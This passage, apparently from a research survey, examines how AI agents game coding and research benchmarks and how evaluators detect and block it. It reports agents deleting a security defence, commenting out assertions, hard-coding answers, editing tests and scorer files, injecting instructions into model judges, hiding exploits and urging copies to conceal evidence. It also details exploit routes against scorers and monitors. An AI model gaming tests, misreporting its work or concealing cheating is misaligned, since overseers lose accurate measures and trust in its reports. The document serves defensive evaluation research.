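These audits took a great deal of expert time. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) automates the search for one kind of fault before any agent attempts the task. It calls a task conflicted when no program could both satisfy the description and pass the tests. Agents often respond to such tasks by cheating. In one case, the description required the agent to preserve a defence against an attack on login sessions, but an altered test conflicted with that requirement. The agent deleted the line that provided the defence and reported that all tests passed.

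SpecGuard uses one language model in three roles. In the first, the model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean, the proof language. In the second, it translates the tests into Lean without judging them. In the third, it writes a connector, a short program that feeds each test's inputs to the specification and compares the result with what the test requires. Lean's kernel then checks a proof of the statement

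¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

The specification and the tests conflict when no implementation can satisfy both. In one task, a date formatter should always print the year with four digits, but an altered test expects "001" for the year 1. The specification returns "0001", so Lean can prove the conflict with a short calculation.

The kernel cannot check whether the Lean versions faithfully represent the English description and the original tests. A manual audit of 60 certificates found 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. One certificate gave the correct verdict, but its proof had no bearing on the test because its connector always returned "false" without reading the test's requirement.

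Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks so that they contradicted the descriptions. They compared SpecGuard with a simpler method in which a model inspects each task five times and the majority verdict counts:

| Method and model | Conflicts found | Certified by Lean | Conflicts wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms on unaltered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
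| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Model as judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly clears far fewer conflicts than the judge does but also finds slightly fewer, because it leaves a third of cases undecided. An evaluator who also held back the undecided tasks would catch about 92% of the conflicts, but would hold back about 24% of sound tasks, or about 120 in a benchmark with 500 sound tasks. SpecGuard adds a certificate that anyone can recheck without trusting the model that wrote it, although a person still has to assess the translation.

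The method did less well on faults that nobody had planted. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol found nine and certified eight of them. It cleared another and left the remaining 12 undecided.

Most of the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified also fall outside this definition of a conflict. A repair that uses the name get_annotation can satisfy both the description and the tests, even though the description gives no reason to choose that name. Weak tests do not conflict with the description either. SpecGuard treats the description as correct, so it does not protect against someone editing it.

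### Correcting a frozen task

Maintainers often freeze a benchmark to keep scores comparable, and may publish a hash of each file. Freezing also preserves any faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks done with Claude's help, describes one such fault in tests from the software project Flipt. A bug made Flipt's "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". The benchmark's tests require the operator to return "false" when given the value 3 and a list without 3, but the correct result is "true". Flipt's developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had copied the old tests. The hashes of those tests would match at every check, even though the tests would fail every correct solution.

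In a versioned correction, the maintainer keeps the old version of the benchmark, releases the new one under its own label with a list of changes, and rescores earlier systems. Editing the tests in place would create two different benchmarks under one name.

The work needed to rescore earlier results depends on what changed. If only a reference answer or the scorer was corrected, the evaluator can rescore the saved outputs. If the problem statement, tools or time limit changed, the evaluator has to run the model again, because the old outputs answer a different task. A new run may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

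Suppose the maintainer openly corrects the scorer that wrongly rejected six repairs in the running example. The system then scores 82.0% on version 1 and 83.2% (416/500) on version 2. If the evaluator publishes both figures, readers can see that the extra 1.2 points came from the change to the scorer. Every other system on the leaderboard needs to be rescored in the same way, since the fix may help some more than others. Shao and colleagues also recommend checking again for shortcuts after any change to the tasks, agents, harness or evaluator. A new environment image might contain a file with the answers.

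Old versions also make faults easier to find. When Biyani and Dvijotham gave SpecGuard both the original and the altered tests, the share of conflicts it detected rose by 17 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. Comparing the two versions showed which condition had changed, and therefore which behaviour to check.

### Silent and deliberate changes

Epoch AI and METR announced their corrections. There are few public cases of someone changing a specification silently or to get a better score. This is weak evidence that such changes are rare, because a silently altered benchmark still produces plausible scores. Outsiders can discover the change only by comparing the current files with an older copy, which they don't have for a private test set such as most of FrontierMath.

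Benchmarks that draw on public software projects are also exposed to changes made by strangers. Biyani and Dvijotham mention a 2026 incident, reported by UK AISI, in which an agent used invented identities to urge an open-source project to accept malicious code. If someone altered a project's tests this way before a benchmark copied them, the faulty tests would be in the specification from its first version, so comparing it with older copies of the benchmark would not reveal the problem.

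## What happens when outputs or scoring files change before scoring?

In the running example, if someone changes 15 failures to passes before the count, the score rises to exactly 85% (425/500), although none of the repairs has improved. Hashes computed after the change will match the false verdicts.

A spot check could also miss the change. A reviewer who picks 30 of the 425 passes at random and regrades them correctly has about a 33% chance of finding none of the 15 false ones.

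### Ways to produce a false pass

The simplest way to tamper with scoring is to edit the tests or the code that runs them. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that an agent can pass tasks in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files. SWE-bench Verified blocks this by restoring the original tests before grading. CAISI searched the SWE-bench Verified logs of five models and found that all five had edited test files at least once, but none gained anything by it.

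The harness can't restore everything, because the agent is supposed to change the program it is repairing. In one of CAISI's logs, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion in the program fail. It commented out the assertion instead, and the task counted as solved.

An agent can also add a file that the scorer trusts. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this on SWE-bench, whose harness restores the listed test files but leaves new files in place. The test program automatically loads certain configuration files, and nine lines in one of them are enough to make almost every task report success. The tests stay intact, so comparing their hashes would not reveal the tampering. If the scorer relies on figures that the system reports about its own work, the agent can write false ones. According to R&D World, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges cases of "cheating on tasks and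 fabricating research results".

Some scorers check the state of a machine instead of a file. In CVE-Bench, the benchmark on which CAISI's logs show agents flooding servers, the scorer repeatedly checks whether the server shows a particular effect, such as no longer responding, but not what caused it. A machine's state also includes its installed packages and the settings that determine which copy of a library a program loads. OpenAI's o3 tried to make the SWE-bench tests load a newer release of the library it was supposed to repair, but this never worked.

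The submission may be a program the scorer has to run. In one task Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent had to write a program to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The agent's program also opened the scorer's description of the robot, reduced the mass of its parts almost to zero and removed the damping from its joints. Almost any movement could then satisfy the physics checks. During its session the agent wrote only its own files, as the task required. The robot changed later, when the scorer ran the program, so even a complete record of system activity would attribute the change to the scorer. The agent's editing history is better evidence, because in one revision the agent left the robot's movements unchanged and corrected the code that located the robot description during scoring.

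Code that runs during scoring can also leak information. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of a task's hidden tests. METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how a scorer worked, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations in lead-up to Hugging Face*.

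### Instructions addressed to a model judge

Some outputs, such as essays or open-ended research, can't be graded by running tests, so the evaluator asks another model to judge them. The judge receives the grading instructions and the system's answer together as text. If the answer contains a sentence addressed to the judge, the judge may treat it as an instruction from the evaluator. This is called prompt injection, and it can raise a score without changing any of the evaluator's files.

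Wang and colleagues list it among their eight classes of benchmark flaw, and blame harnesses that insert the answer into the judge's prompt without carefully marking it off as material for grading (escaping it). They cite 2024 work by Raina, Liusie and Gales on universal attacks, in which the same added text works on many answers.

In the audit by Wang and colleagues, flaws of this class were among the less severe, and none of the ten benchmarks had one as its main weakness. But they list only one of the ten, WebArena, as using a model judge, so the audit is weak evidence about benchmarks that depend on judges. The effect of an injection also varies with the task and the grading model.

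Evaluators also increasingly use models to look for cheating. These monitors, like the judges that score the agent's work, read text that the agent wrote, so an agent could try to influence both.

### Which benchmarks can an attacker beat?

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to study how much an attacker could gain, regardless of what models do in ordinary runs. It directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent first finds where the scorer handles anything the tested system can influence. It then searches those places for the eight classes of flaw, writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

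BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the variety of tasks kept its score below 90%. The main weakness was most often poor separation between agent and scorer, or trust in output that the agent can influence.

BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws, but this count is weaker evidence than the working exploits, which other people can repeat. Many flaws affect only one task, and some are harmless unless combined with others. When Zheng and colleagues ran BenchJack on three benchmarks with exploit generation switched off, they could not connect most of its findings to a concrete path to the score.

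Even if an attacker can beat a benchmark, many of its scores may be legitimate. To know whether a particular score is inflated, someone has to examine the runs behind it. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. About a quarter of its correct answers came from copying the real fixes from the projects' commit histories. Without those answers, the score would be about 61%.

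Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones, and its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds on those four, it could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks, and none on WebArena and OSWorld. A stronger attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed. The benchmarks that remained exploitable had design problems that patches could not fix, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

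### How often do agents cheat in ordinary runs?

Hamin and Edelman reviewed logs that CAISI had collected for other purposes, so nobody had set up the runs to provoke cheating. A model-based tool flagged suspicious transcripts, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating. The rates cover only runs in which cheating led to a pass, and they are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases.

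Cybench is a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. In 0.3% of its logs, the agent succeeded by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. On SWE-bench Verified, in 0.1% of logs the agent succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code, and in 0.2% it did so by disabling checks or writing code that fitted only the tests. The highest rate, 4.8%, was on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench.

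These averages hide large differences between models. CAISI had one run per model on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 2,490 runs for the five models. All five successful cases of disabled checks or test-specific code came from o4-mini, a rate of about 1% for that model. On CVE-Bench the differences were between tasks, and several models found loopholes in the same few of its 15 tasks.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model in the Cybench logs tried to guess a flag on at least one task, some of them in most of their attempts, and no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited test files on eight tasks and cheated successfully by other means on five. The rate of successful cheating can therefore be low because the scorer is well protected, even when the model often tries to cheat.

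Some of this cheating broke no stated rule. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that its old Cybench prompt did not forbid searching for walkthroughs, and that its CVE-Bench prompt did not require agents to use the named flaw. CAISI has since added both rules. Clearer rules make comparisons fairer, because otherwise a model that follows an unstated expectation scores lower than one that ignores it. The added rules also reduced false alarms from CAISI's tool.

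### Three detectors compared

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to detect tampering. For each of 154 hard programming-contest problems, they gave the agent a folder with the problem, an empty solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could read and edit everything in the folder. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

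The first detector was a set of held-out tests. For each problem, Gabor and colleagues kept back 30% of the test cases, up to ten. A program that only stores the answers to the visible tests should fail the held-out ones. Human reviewers confirmed 14 cases of reward hacking across the three agents, and the held-out tests caught seven of them. In three others, the agent failed even the visible tests, so it gained nothing. The remaining four passed all the tests, although one of these solutions was correct. The held-out tests also wrongly flagged four programs that weren't cheating but were too slow or missed a special case.

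Another detector checked for changes to the test files. It flagged one edit and five deletions, all by Gemini CLI. None of them raised a score. The run with the edit contained a correct solution, and the deletions came after the tests had passed, apparently because the agent was tidying up. The detector could not find hard-coded answers, since an agent can write those into its solution without changing the tests.

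The third detector was a model that read the problem and the final program and judged whether the program was legitimate. With GPT-5 as the judge, it missed no confirmed case on the 145 problems with sound tests and raised one false alarm. On the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the description, it missed two cases and raised two false alarms. The judge did not see the tests, so a program written to match a wrong test looked like an honest mistake.

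These results favour the model judge, but they rest on about a dozen confirmed cases in the submissions from Codex and Claude Code. Gabor and colleagues also assumed that nearly all unflagged programs were legitimate, with only a spot check. Hard-coded answers are easy to see in a short contest solution but harder to find in a larger project.

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's study of GPT-5, in which 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) contained reward hacking. The monitor missed 16.7% of cheating runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest ones. At those rates, it would flag about 64 of every 1,000 runs, and only about 19 of those would have involved cheating, so somebody has to read the flagged transcripts before marking any of the runs as failures.

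### When exploits happen during a run

Zheng and colleagues compiled a corpus of 456 runs that shows how exploits develop. They drew the runs from a pool that included 23,648 runs on SkillsBench, 7,834 on ClawsBench and public checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3. They kept only runs with complete records, including the task files, the agent's actions and the scorer's records. Three annotators independently reviewed every run. The 314 runs with reward hacking contained 419 separate episodes.

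Zheng and colleagues measured when each exploit happened on a scale from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end. The median first attempt came at 0.60 and the median first success at 0.76. The gap between them is not the typical time from an attempt to its success, because failed attempts count only towards the first median. Both figures show that agents usually do legitimate work before attempting an exploit. An inspection of the workspace at the start of the run would find the opportunity but not the exploit, and by the end the agent may have left a normal-looking answer.

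Of the 110 episodes that began with one kind of failure and ended with another, many ended when the harness counted a crash or malformed output as a pass.

The 69% share of runs with reward hacking depends heavily on which runs Zheng and colleagues selected, so it does not show how often agents cheat. SkillsBench and ClawsBench supplied 73 of the 456 runs, and 62 of those 73 (85%) contain reward hacking. Those 62 are only 0.2% of the 31,482 runs in the pool from those two benchmarks. The true share in the pool may be much higher, since the other runs in it are not labeled for reward hacking, but the corpus gives no way to estimate it. The other 383 of the 456 runs come from just 58 Terminal-Bench 3 tasks.

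The corpus also shows that a transcript may reveal little. Zheng and colleagues gave a model the task, the agent's transcript and the final result, and asked whether the run contained reward hacking. Its accuracy over three trials was about 36%. By majority vote it missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, while a coin toss would average 50% for both. Results this far below chance suggest that the model was partly applying a different standard from the annotators, who could also see from the scorer's records whether an attempt could have affected the score at all.

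### Why the reported rates differ so much

The published rates range from a fraction of a percent to more than two thirds:

| Runs | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's SWE-bench Verified logs | Confirmed cheating that led to a pass | 0.1% by looking up newer code; 0.2% by disabling checks or fitting the tests |
| CAISI's CVE-Bench logs | Confirmed cheating that led to a pass | 4.8% |
| Gabor and colleagues, 145 sound problems | Hard-coded answers or edited tests, successful or not | 0.7% to 2.1%, depending on the agent |
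| Gabor and colleagues, nine ambiguous problems | Hard-coded answers or edited tests, successful or not | 22% to 44%, depending on the agent |
| METR's tests of o3, cited by Gabor and colleagues | Reward hacking | 0.7% on one task suite; 30.4% on another |
| Corpus of Zheng and colleagues | Reward hacking, including failed attempts | 69% of selected runs |

Task design has a large effect. METR's figure for o3 is more than 40 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks.

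An agent also has more reason to cheat when honest work cannot pass. One of the ambiguous problems asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for the simplest input the test accepts only the pair (20250126, 1). An agent can get that pair only by copying it from the tests. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems and on one of the 145 sound ones.

Yet impossible tasks do not always lead to cheating. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered the tests of existing benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass. CAISI's *Background* reports that some leading models then cheated in most cases. But on the contest problems in that study, the cheating rate was about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 44% and 33% on the ambiguous problems used by Gabor and colleagues. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be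 more willing to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since there were only nine ambiguous problems.

The same runs can produce a reward-hacking rate several times higher under a broader definition. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote programs that solved small inputs properly and printed a fixed guess for large ones. GPT-5, acting as judge, marked 4.5% of Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking, or 25.3% if these shortcuts are included. Differing definitions also make it hard to compare CAISI's rates with the 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in UK AISI's cyber tests, reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI counts actions outside the scope of the task, while CAISI counts only cheating that produced a pass.

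### How should cheating count towards the score?

An evaluator that finds cheating still has to decide how to score those runs. Suppose the system in the running example has 425 recorded passes out of 500, and the evaluator discovers that the system cheated on 15 of them. Counting the 15 as failures gives 410/500, or 82.0%. Leaving them as passes gives 85.0%. Discarding them gives 410/485, or 84.5%. All three scores come from the same outputs, but only 85.0% reaches the pass mark.

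For GPT-5.6 Sol the choice made far more difference. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
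| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The spread comes from the curve that METR fits to the passes and failures. If the cheated runs count as failures, the curve crosses 50% at about 11 hours. If they count as successes, the longest tasks contain too few failures to bring the curve down, and it crosses 50% far beyond the lengths that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval exceeds five years of full-time work.

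Each of the three treatments can distort the estimate of the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure accurately reflects how often the model solved the tasks as set, but underestimates its ability if it could have solved some of them honestly. Counting cheating as success makes sense only if the exploit required the ability being tested. Discarding the tasks where the model cheated is fair only if it would have done about as well on them as on others of the same length. If it cheats mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail, discarding them makes it look too capable.

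The usual rule also depends on detecting cheating accurately. Missed cheating raises the estimate because the run still counts as a success, and a false alarm lowers it by turning an honest success into a failure. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so different instructions might have produced a different horizon.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores and also had to approve METR's post under a non-disclosure agreement. METR understood this review to cover only confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR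 warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious misbehaviour. A sharp fall in detected cheating in later models could mean that they cheat less, or that they have learned to hide it. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Wang and colleagues mention a similar case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model deleted its exploit after running it. METR argues that to tell whether a model is cheating less or hiding it, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

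## How can scoring be kept out of the evaluated system's reach?

Many of the exploits described so far worked because the agent could read, change or replace something that the scorer relied on. An evaluator can prevent many of these exploits by running the agent and the scorer in separate environments and controlling what passes between them.

### From a clean start to a recorded score

In the running example, the evaluator would start each of the 500 repairs in a new container built from the same saved image, so that nothing one attempt leaves behind can affect the next. Shao and colleagues found such a loophole in CoreWars, a Terminal-Bench task in which the evaluator's state persisted.

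The container should hold the faulty program and the description of the fault, but not the scorer's tests, the official repair or later versions of the code. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a fix for the automation tool Ansible, the agent found the official repair and the hidden tests inside its container. It ran the tests, confirmed that its files were identical to the official ones, and submitted the official repair as its own.

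Agents may also find answers online, so CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. Its cyber evaluations still let agents install packages and visit approved sites, because agents often have good reasons to go online, such as reading a program's documentation. Blocking all internet access could make a model look less capable than it would be in practice.

When the agent finishes, the harness copies out only the files the evaluator named in advance. For a repair, this might be a patch (a list of changes to the program's source files). It leaves everything else behind, including any configuration file the test program would load automatically. The file format also matters. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly found scorers that opened the agent's file with Python's pickle module, which can run code hidden in a file while loading it. A plain data format such as JSON avoids this.

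The scorer then runs with a clean copy of the tests in a second container that the agent has never been able to reach. A repair is a program, so the scorer still has to run code that the agent wrote. That code should not be able to change the process that records the verdict.

The scorer should record a pass only if the tests finished and reported one. A crash, a timeout, or missing or malformed output should count as a failure. The agent benchmark WildClawBench gave full marks to an empty submission. When Shao and colleagues rescored it with a check that the submission was valid, it scored zero. Some crashes are the evaluator's fault, for instance when a machine runs out of memory. The evaluator can repeat those attempts if it set the rule for repeats beforehand and records both attempts.

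Throughout the run, a recorder outside the agent's container logs file access, network requests, the files the agent submits and the score. The agent has no permission to write to this log, but the evaluator's staff could edit it undetected unless they store it in a form that reveals changes.

### Two defences, tested separately and together

*RewardHackingAgents* measures the effects of two of these steps. In its three tasks, an agent tries to improve a model that predicts credit risk, a model that classifies small images from CIFAR-10, and a model that judges whether sentences from SST-2 are positive or negative. The agent's workspace contains a training script, an evaluation script and the data. The agent proposes edits, and the harness applies them, trains the model and computes its score. The agent can cheat by editing the evaluation script or by letting the training script read the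 test data.

The benchmark has four sets of rules, called trust regimes. One has no defences, two each apply a different defence, and the last applies both. Each regime was run with two language models driving the agents. Each combination of regime and model had 120 episodes with a scripted attacker that tried both ways of cheating, 120 with a control agent that made no edits, and 240 with "natural" agents. The natural agents came in two versions. Their prompt asked them to improve the metric and did not mention tampering or test data.

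The results were the same for both backbones:

| Trust regime | Scripted attacker falsified the metric | Scripted attacker trained on test data | Natural agents compromised the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring with a clean copy of the evaluation code | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No access to test data during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both defences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

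The scripted columns show that each defence works against one known attack. The script repeats the same attack in every episode, so these results do not estimate how often a defence would work against a new one.

The natural agents edited the evaluation script, but the logs show no instance of them reading the test data during training. However, the logs can miss files opened by a separate program that the training script starts.

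The 50% tampering rate may reflect the choice of agents. Each of the two natural agents supplied half of the episodes, so the rate would be exactly 50% if one always tampered and the other never did. That would also explain why the rate is the same for two backbones of very different sizes. This is a guess, because the paper pools the two agents' results. If it is right, adding a third agent that never tampered would have lowered the rate to 33%.

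Both backbones are also much weaker than frontier models. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters and the Qwen1.5 model has 7 billion, which was already small in 2024. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from leading developers and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. The tasks and definitions differ, but those results don't suggest that stronger models tamper half the time.

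The control agent triggered no false positives in any regime. This is a fairly easy test, because the control agent edits nothing and so cannot set off a detector that looks for edits. An honest agent that fixed a real bug in the evaluation script would be a harder case, since the benchmark counts any change to that script as an attempt to tamper.

Scoring with clean code added about 25% to 31% to the median running time of the natural agents' episodes. For the control agent, both defences together added only about 2%. *RewardHackingAgents* attributes the difference to active agents running the evaluation more often, which triggers more of the trusted checks.

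### Which kinds of isolation help most?

Zheng and colleagues compared a wider range of measures using the 419 exploit episodes in their corpus, which came from 178 task packages. A task package is a task's files and configuration at a fixed version. For each measure, they worked out which exploits it would have made impossible on its own. They counted a package as closed under one of the seven integrity conditions only if the measure would have stopped every exploit in the package that broke that condition.

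| Measure, used alone | Exposed packages it would have closed |
|---|---|
| Separate scoring environment | 82% to 95% on each of I1 to I4 |
| Hiding the scorer's files until scoring | Most of the same benefit on I1 |
| Running the agent as a user without special privileges | About half on I1 and I2 |
| Making task files read-only | About a third on I2 |
| Restricting system calls and privileges | 2% |
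| Blocking network access | 2% |
| New environment for each trial | None |
| Limits on computing resources | None |

Conditions I1 to I4 cover an agent that sees protected material (I1), controls something of the scorer's (I2), passes on undeclared files (I3) or supplies its own score (I4). Only a separate scoring environment closed any packages on I3 or I4. Hiding files did nearly as well as a separate environment on I1, because most leaks came from files in the agent's own environment.

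None of the measures affected I5, which forbids counting a failure as a pass, or I7, which requires an accepted result to mean what the benchmark intends. Both depend on how the scorer interprets its input, so a scorer that counts a timeout as a pass will do so on any machine.

These percentages describe past exploits, and nobody reran the agents with the measures in place. An agent that found one route closed might have looked for another. The percentages also depend on the mix of tasks. Of the 178 packages, 146 came from Terminal-Bench 3, and the exploits in the corpus were mostly local, which is why the figure for blocking network access is low. But in a test by the evaluation company Scale AI, described by NIST, blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%. A new environment for each trial would have blocked none of the exploits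 in this corpus, but it would have mattered in a task where earlier runs left something useful behind.

### Exploits that pass through the permitted route

The Lean proof and the customer records described at the start both come from Terminal-Bench 3, and both runs received full marks even though their scorers were isolated.

In the Lean run, the false proof and the option that switched off the kernel's check (debug.skipKernelTC) both reached the scorer in the patch the agent was supposed to submit. The evaluator could reject any patch that contains this option, but another setting might have the same effect. A more general fix would be to take all settings from the scorer's own copy and run the kernel on the finished proof.

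In the same run, the agent also tried to edit the project's saved build files, then gave up. The attempt was suspicious, but the edit never became part of the patch and had no effect on the score. An investigator who stopped at this edit would have correctly accused the agent but cited the wrong action, leaving the actual exploit open.

For the customer records, the downloaded answers were in the one file the agent was supposed to submit, and they passed all ten tests. The scorer read only that file, so it could not detect the copying.

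Blocking internet access would have prevented the download, but it would not have helped if the model had memorised the answers during training. The general defence is to keep and examine evidence of how the agent arrived at its answer.

### Checking the path to the score

BenchShield keeps scoring out of the agent's reach in two stages. Before the run, a program reads the task's files and drafts a task binding, which states the role of each file and what may pass to the scorer. In the customer records task, the binding reserves the correct groupings for the scorer and lets the agent read the billing records. The agent may use the internet but not the public copy of the answers. The binding also names one file as the submission and assigns a reviewer to determine whether the agent inferred the groups or copied them.

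The checker then uses taint analysis, a technique from software security. It marks everything the agent controls and everything it should not see, as well as failures and leftovers from earlier runs. It follows each mark along every route through the task and reports where one reaches a forbidden place, such as where a file the agent can edit feeds into the scorer.

Zheng and colleagues tested this first stage on known exploits from three benchmarks. Over five trials, BenchShield found the complete chain of weaknesses for 77% to 100% of the exploits, depending on the benchmark, compared with 23% to 94% for BenchJack. The comparison somewhat favours BenchShield, because BenchJack ran without its exploit generator and reviewers had to translate its findings into BenchShield's categories. On Terminal-Bench 3, the most varied of the three, a single BenchShield trial found 66% of the chains on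 average. All five trials together identified the exact channel the agent had used in only 43% of cases.

An agent may not have exploited a task's weakness, so the second stage examines the run itself and returns one of four verdicts. "Checked" means the run passed all the required checks. "VectorExposed" means the task has a weakness but no evidence shows that the agent used it. "AgentViolation" means the agent tried or used a forbidden route, and "Inconclusive" means the evidence is missing or contradictory.

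To test the verdicts, Zheng and colleagues chose 60 tasks on which the answer depended on evidence from the run. They planned three runs per task, of which 144 could actually take place:

| Type of run | Runs | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reference solution | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent on a task with a weakness | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
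| Replay of a known exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 144 | 121 | 5 | 18 |

The checker gave a verdict on 126 of the 144 runs (87.5%). It was right about 121, which is 96% of its verdicts and 84% of all runs. Three of the five wrong verdicts falsely accused honest runs. The other two were on exploits, where the checker reported the weakness but did not report that the agent had used it. It did not mark any exploit as "Checked".

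Zheng and colleagues compare BenchShield's 96% accuracy with the 36% of a model that saw only the task, the transcript and the result. The two figures come from different samples. The transcript-only model apparently judged 80 runs, half of them with reward hacking, and had to answer yes or no each time, while BenchShield could decline to answer. BenchShield's sample also included the 34 reference solutions, which were easy to clear, but they don't explain the gap, because its accuracy without them would still be 94.6% (87 of 92). But other model judges can do better. The judge that Gabor and colleagues tested, which read short programs instead of long transcripts, missed no confirmed case on problems with sound tests.

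Some of BenchShield's advantage comes from reviewing the submission together with its history. In two cases described earlier, the simulated robot and the program for grading mathematics answers, the agent's recorded actions broke none of the first six conditions. BenchShield gave a model the submitted files, the edits that produced them and the purpose of the task, and the model identified both exploits. BenchShield attributes a problem to the task's design by default, and to the agent only when there is positive evidence.

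The recorder sits outside the container and cannot see the agent's individual commands, so BenchShield reconstructs them from the tool calls that the agent's software reports. If BenchShield cannot interpret a command, it withholds a clean verdict. Some direct network connections do not appear in the tool calls, so a run that used one could look cleaner than it was.

The checks on the first six conditions take less than two minutes per run and need no language model. The full process, with its team of model reviewers, costs $5 to $10 per run, or $2,500 to $5,000 for the 500 tasks in the running example. BenchShield can check only benchmarks that run on the BenchFlow framework.

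### What a review of stored evidence adds

HackDetect works on finished runs, so evaluators can apply it to an existing benchmark without rebuilding the infrastructure. For each run, it needs an audit bundle, which is a folder containing the specification, transcript, submission and score record. It sometimes also needs a comparison score from the same task without the shortcut.

A filter first flags events that deserve a closer look, such as the agent reading a private file, and deliberately flags more than necessary. A model then judges the events one at a time. It can open files in the bundle but cannot run commands or go online. To call a score misleading, it normally has to establish that the benchmark made a shortcut available, that the agent used it and that the scorer gave credit for the result. If the agent read a hidden file but did not use it, the score stands. An exception is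 a full score for an empty submission, which is misleading even though the agent did not exploit the scorer.

The judge must cite the exact event, file or line behind each finding, and HackDetect rejects citations to anything not in the bundle. This catches invented evidence and lets another reader follow the argument. The bundle also keeps the judge's prompt, its settings and a list of the passages it opened, so a second reviewer can see what the judge overlooked.

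Shao and colleagues compared HackDetect with human labels on 53 runs from Frontier Science, a set of research questions from OpenAI. HackDetect found 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied from the source paper, and wrongly flagged two of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer. In the other three runs, the agent had answered from memory without using tools, which HackDetect does not count as copying.

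Of the 31 runs it flagged as copied, 29 were, a precision of 94%. That figure depends on how common copying was in the sample. If only 10 in every 100 runs involved copying, the same error rates would produce about 8 correct flags and 15 false ones. The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain because the test included only 12 honest runs.

In the larger audit, HackDetect flagged the scores of 331 of 494 passing Frontier Science runs (67%) as misleading, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied from it. A separate scoring environment would not have prevented this, because the answers were on the public web. The rates for several other benchmarks in the audit are weak evidence about those benchmarks as a whole, because Shao and colleagues chose those runs for looking suspicious.

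Review can also expose shortcuts that look like good engineering. Shao and colleagues constructed one in a benchmark that measures how fast a program runs. The benchmark used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed run, so the agent's program saved its answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Saving results for later is an ordinary programming technique, so a reviewer can see the problem only by comparing the program with the timing procedure.

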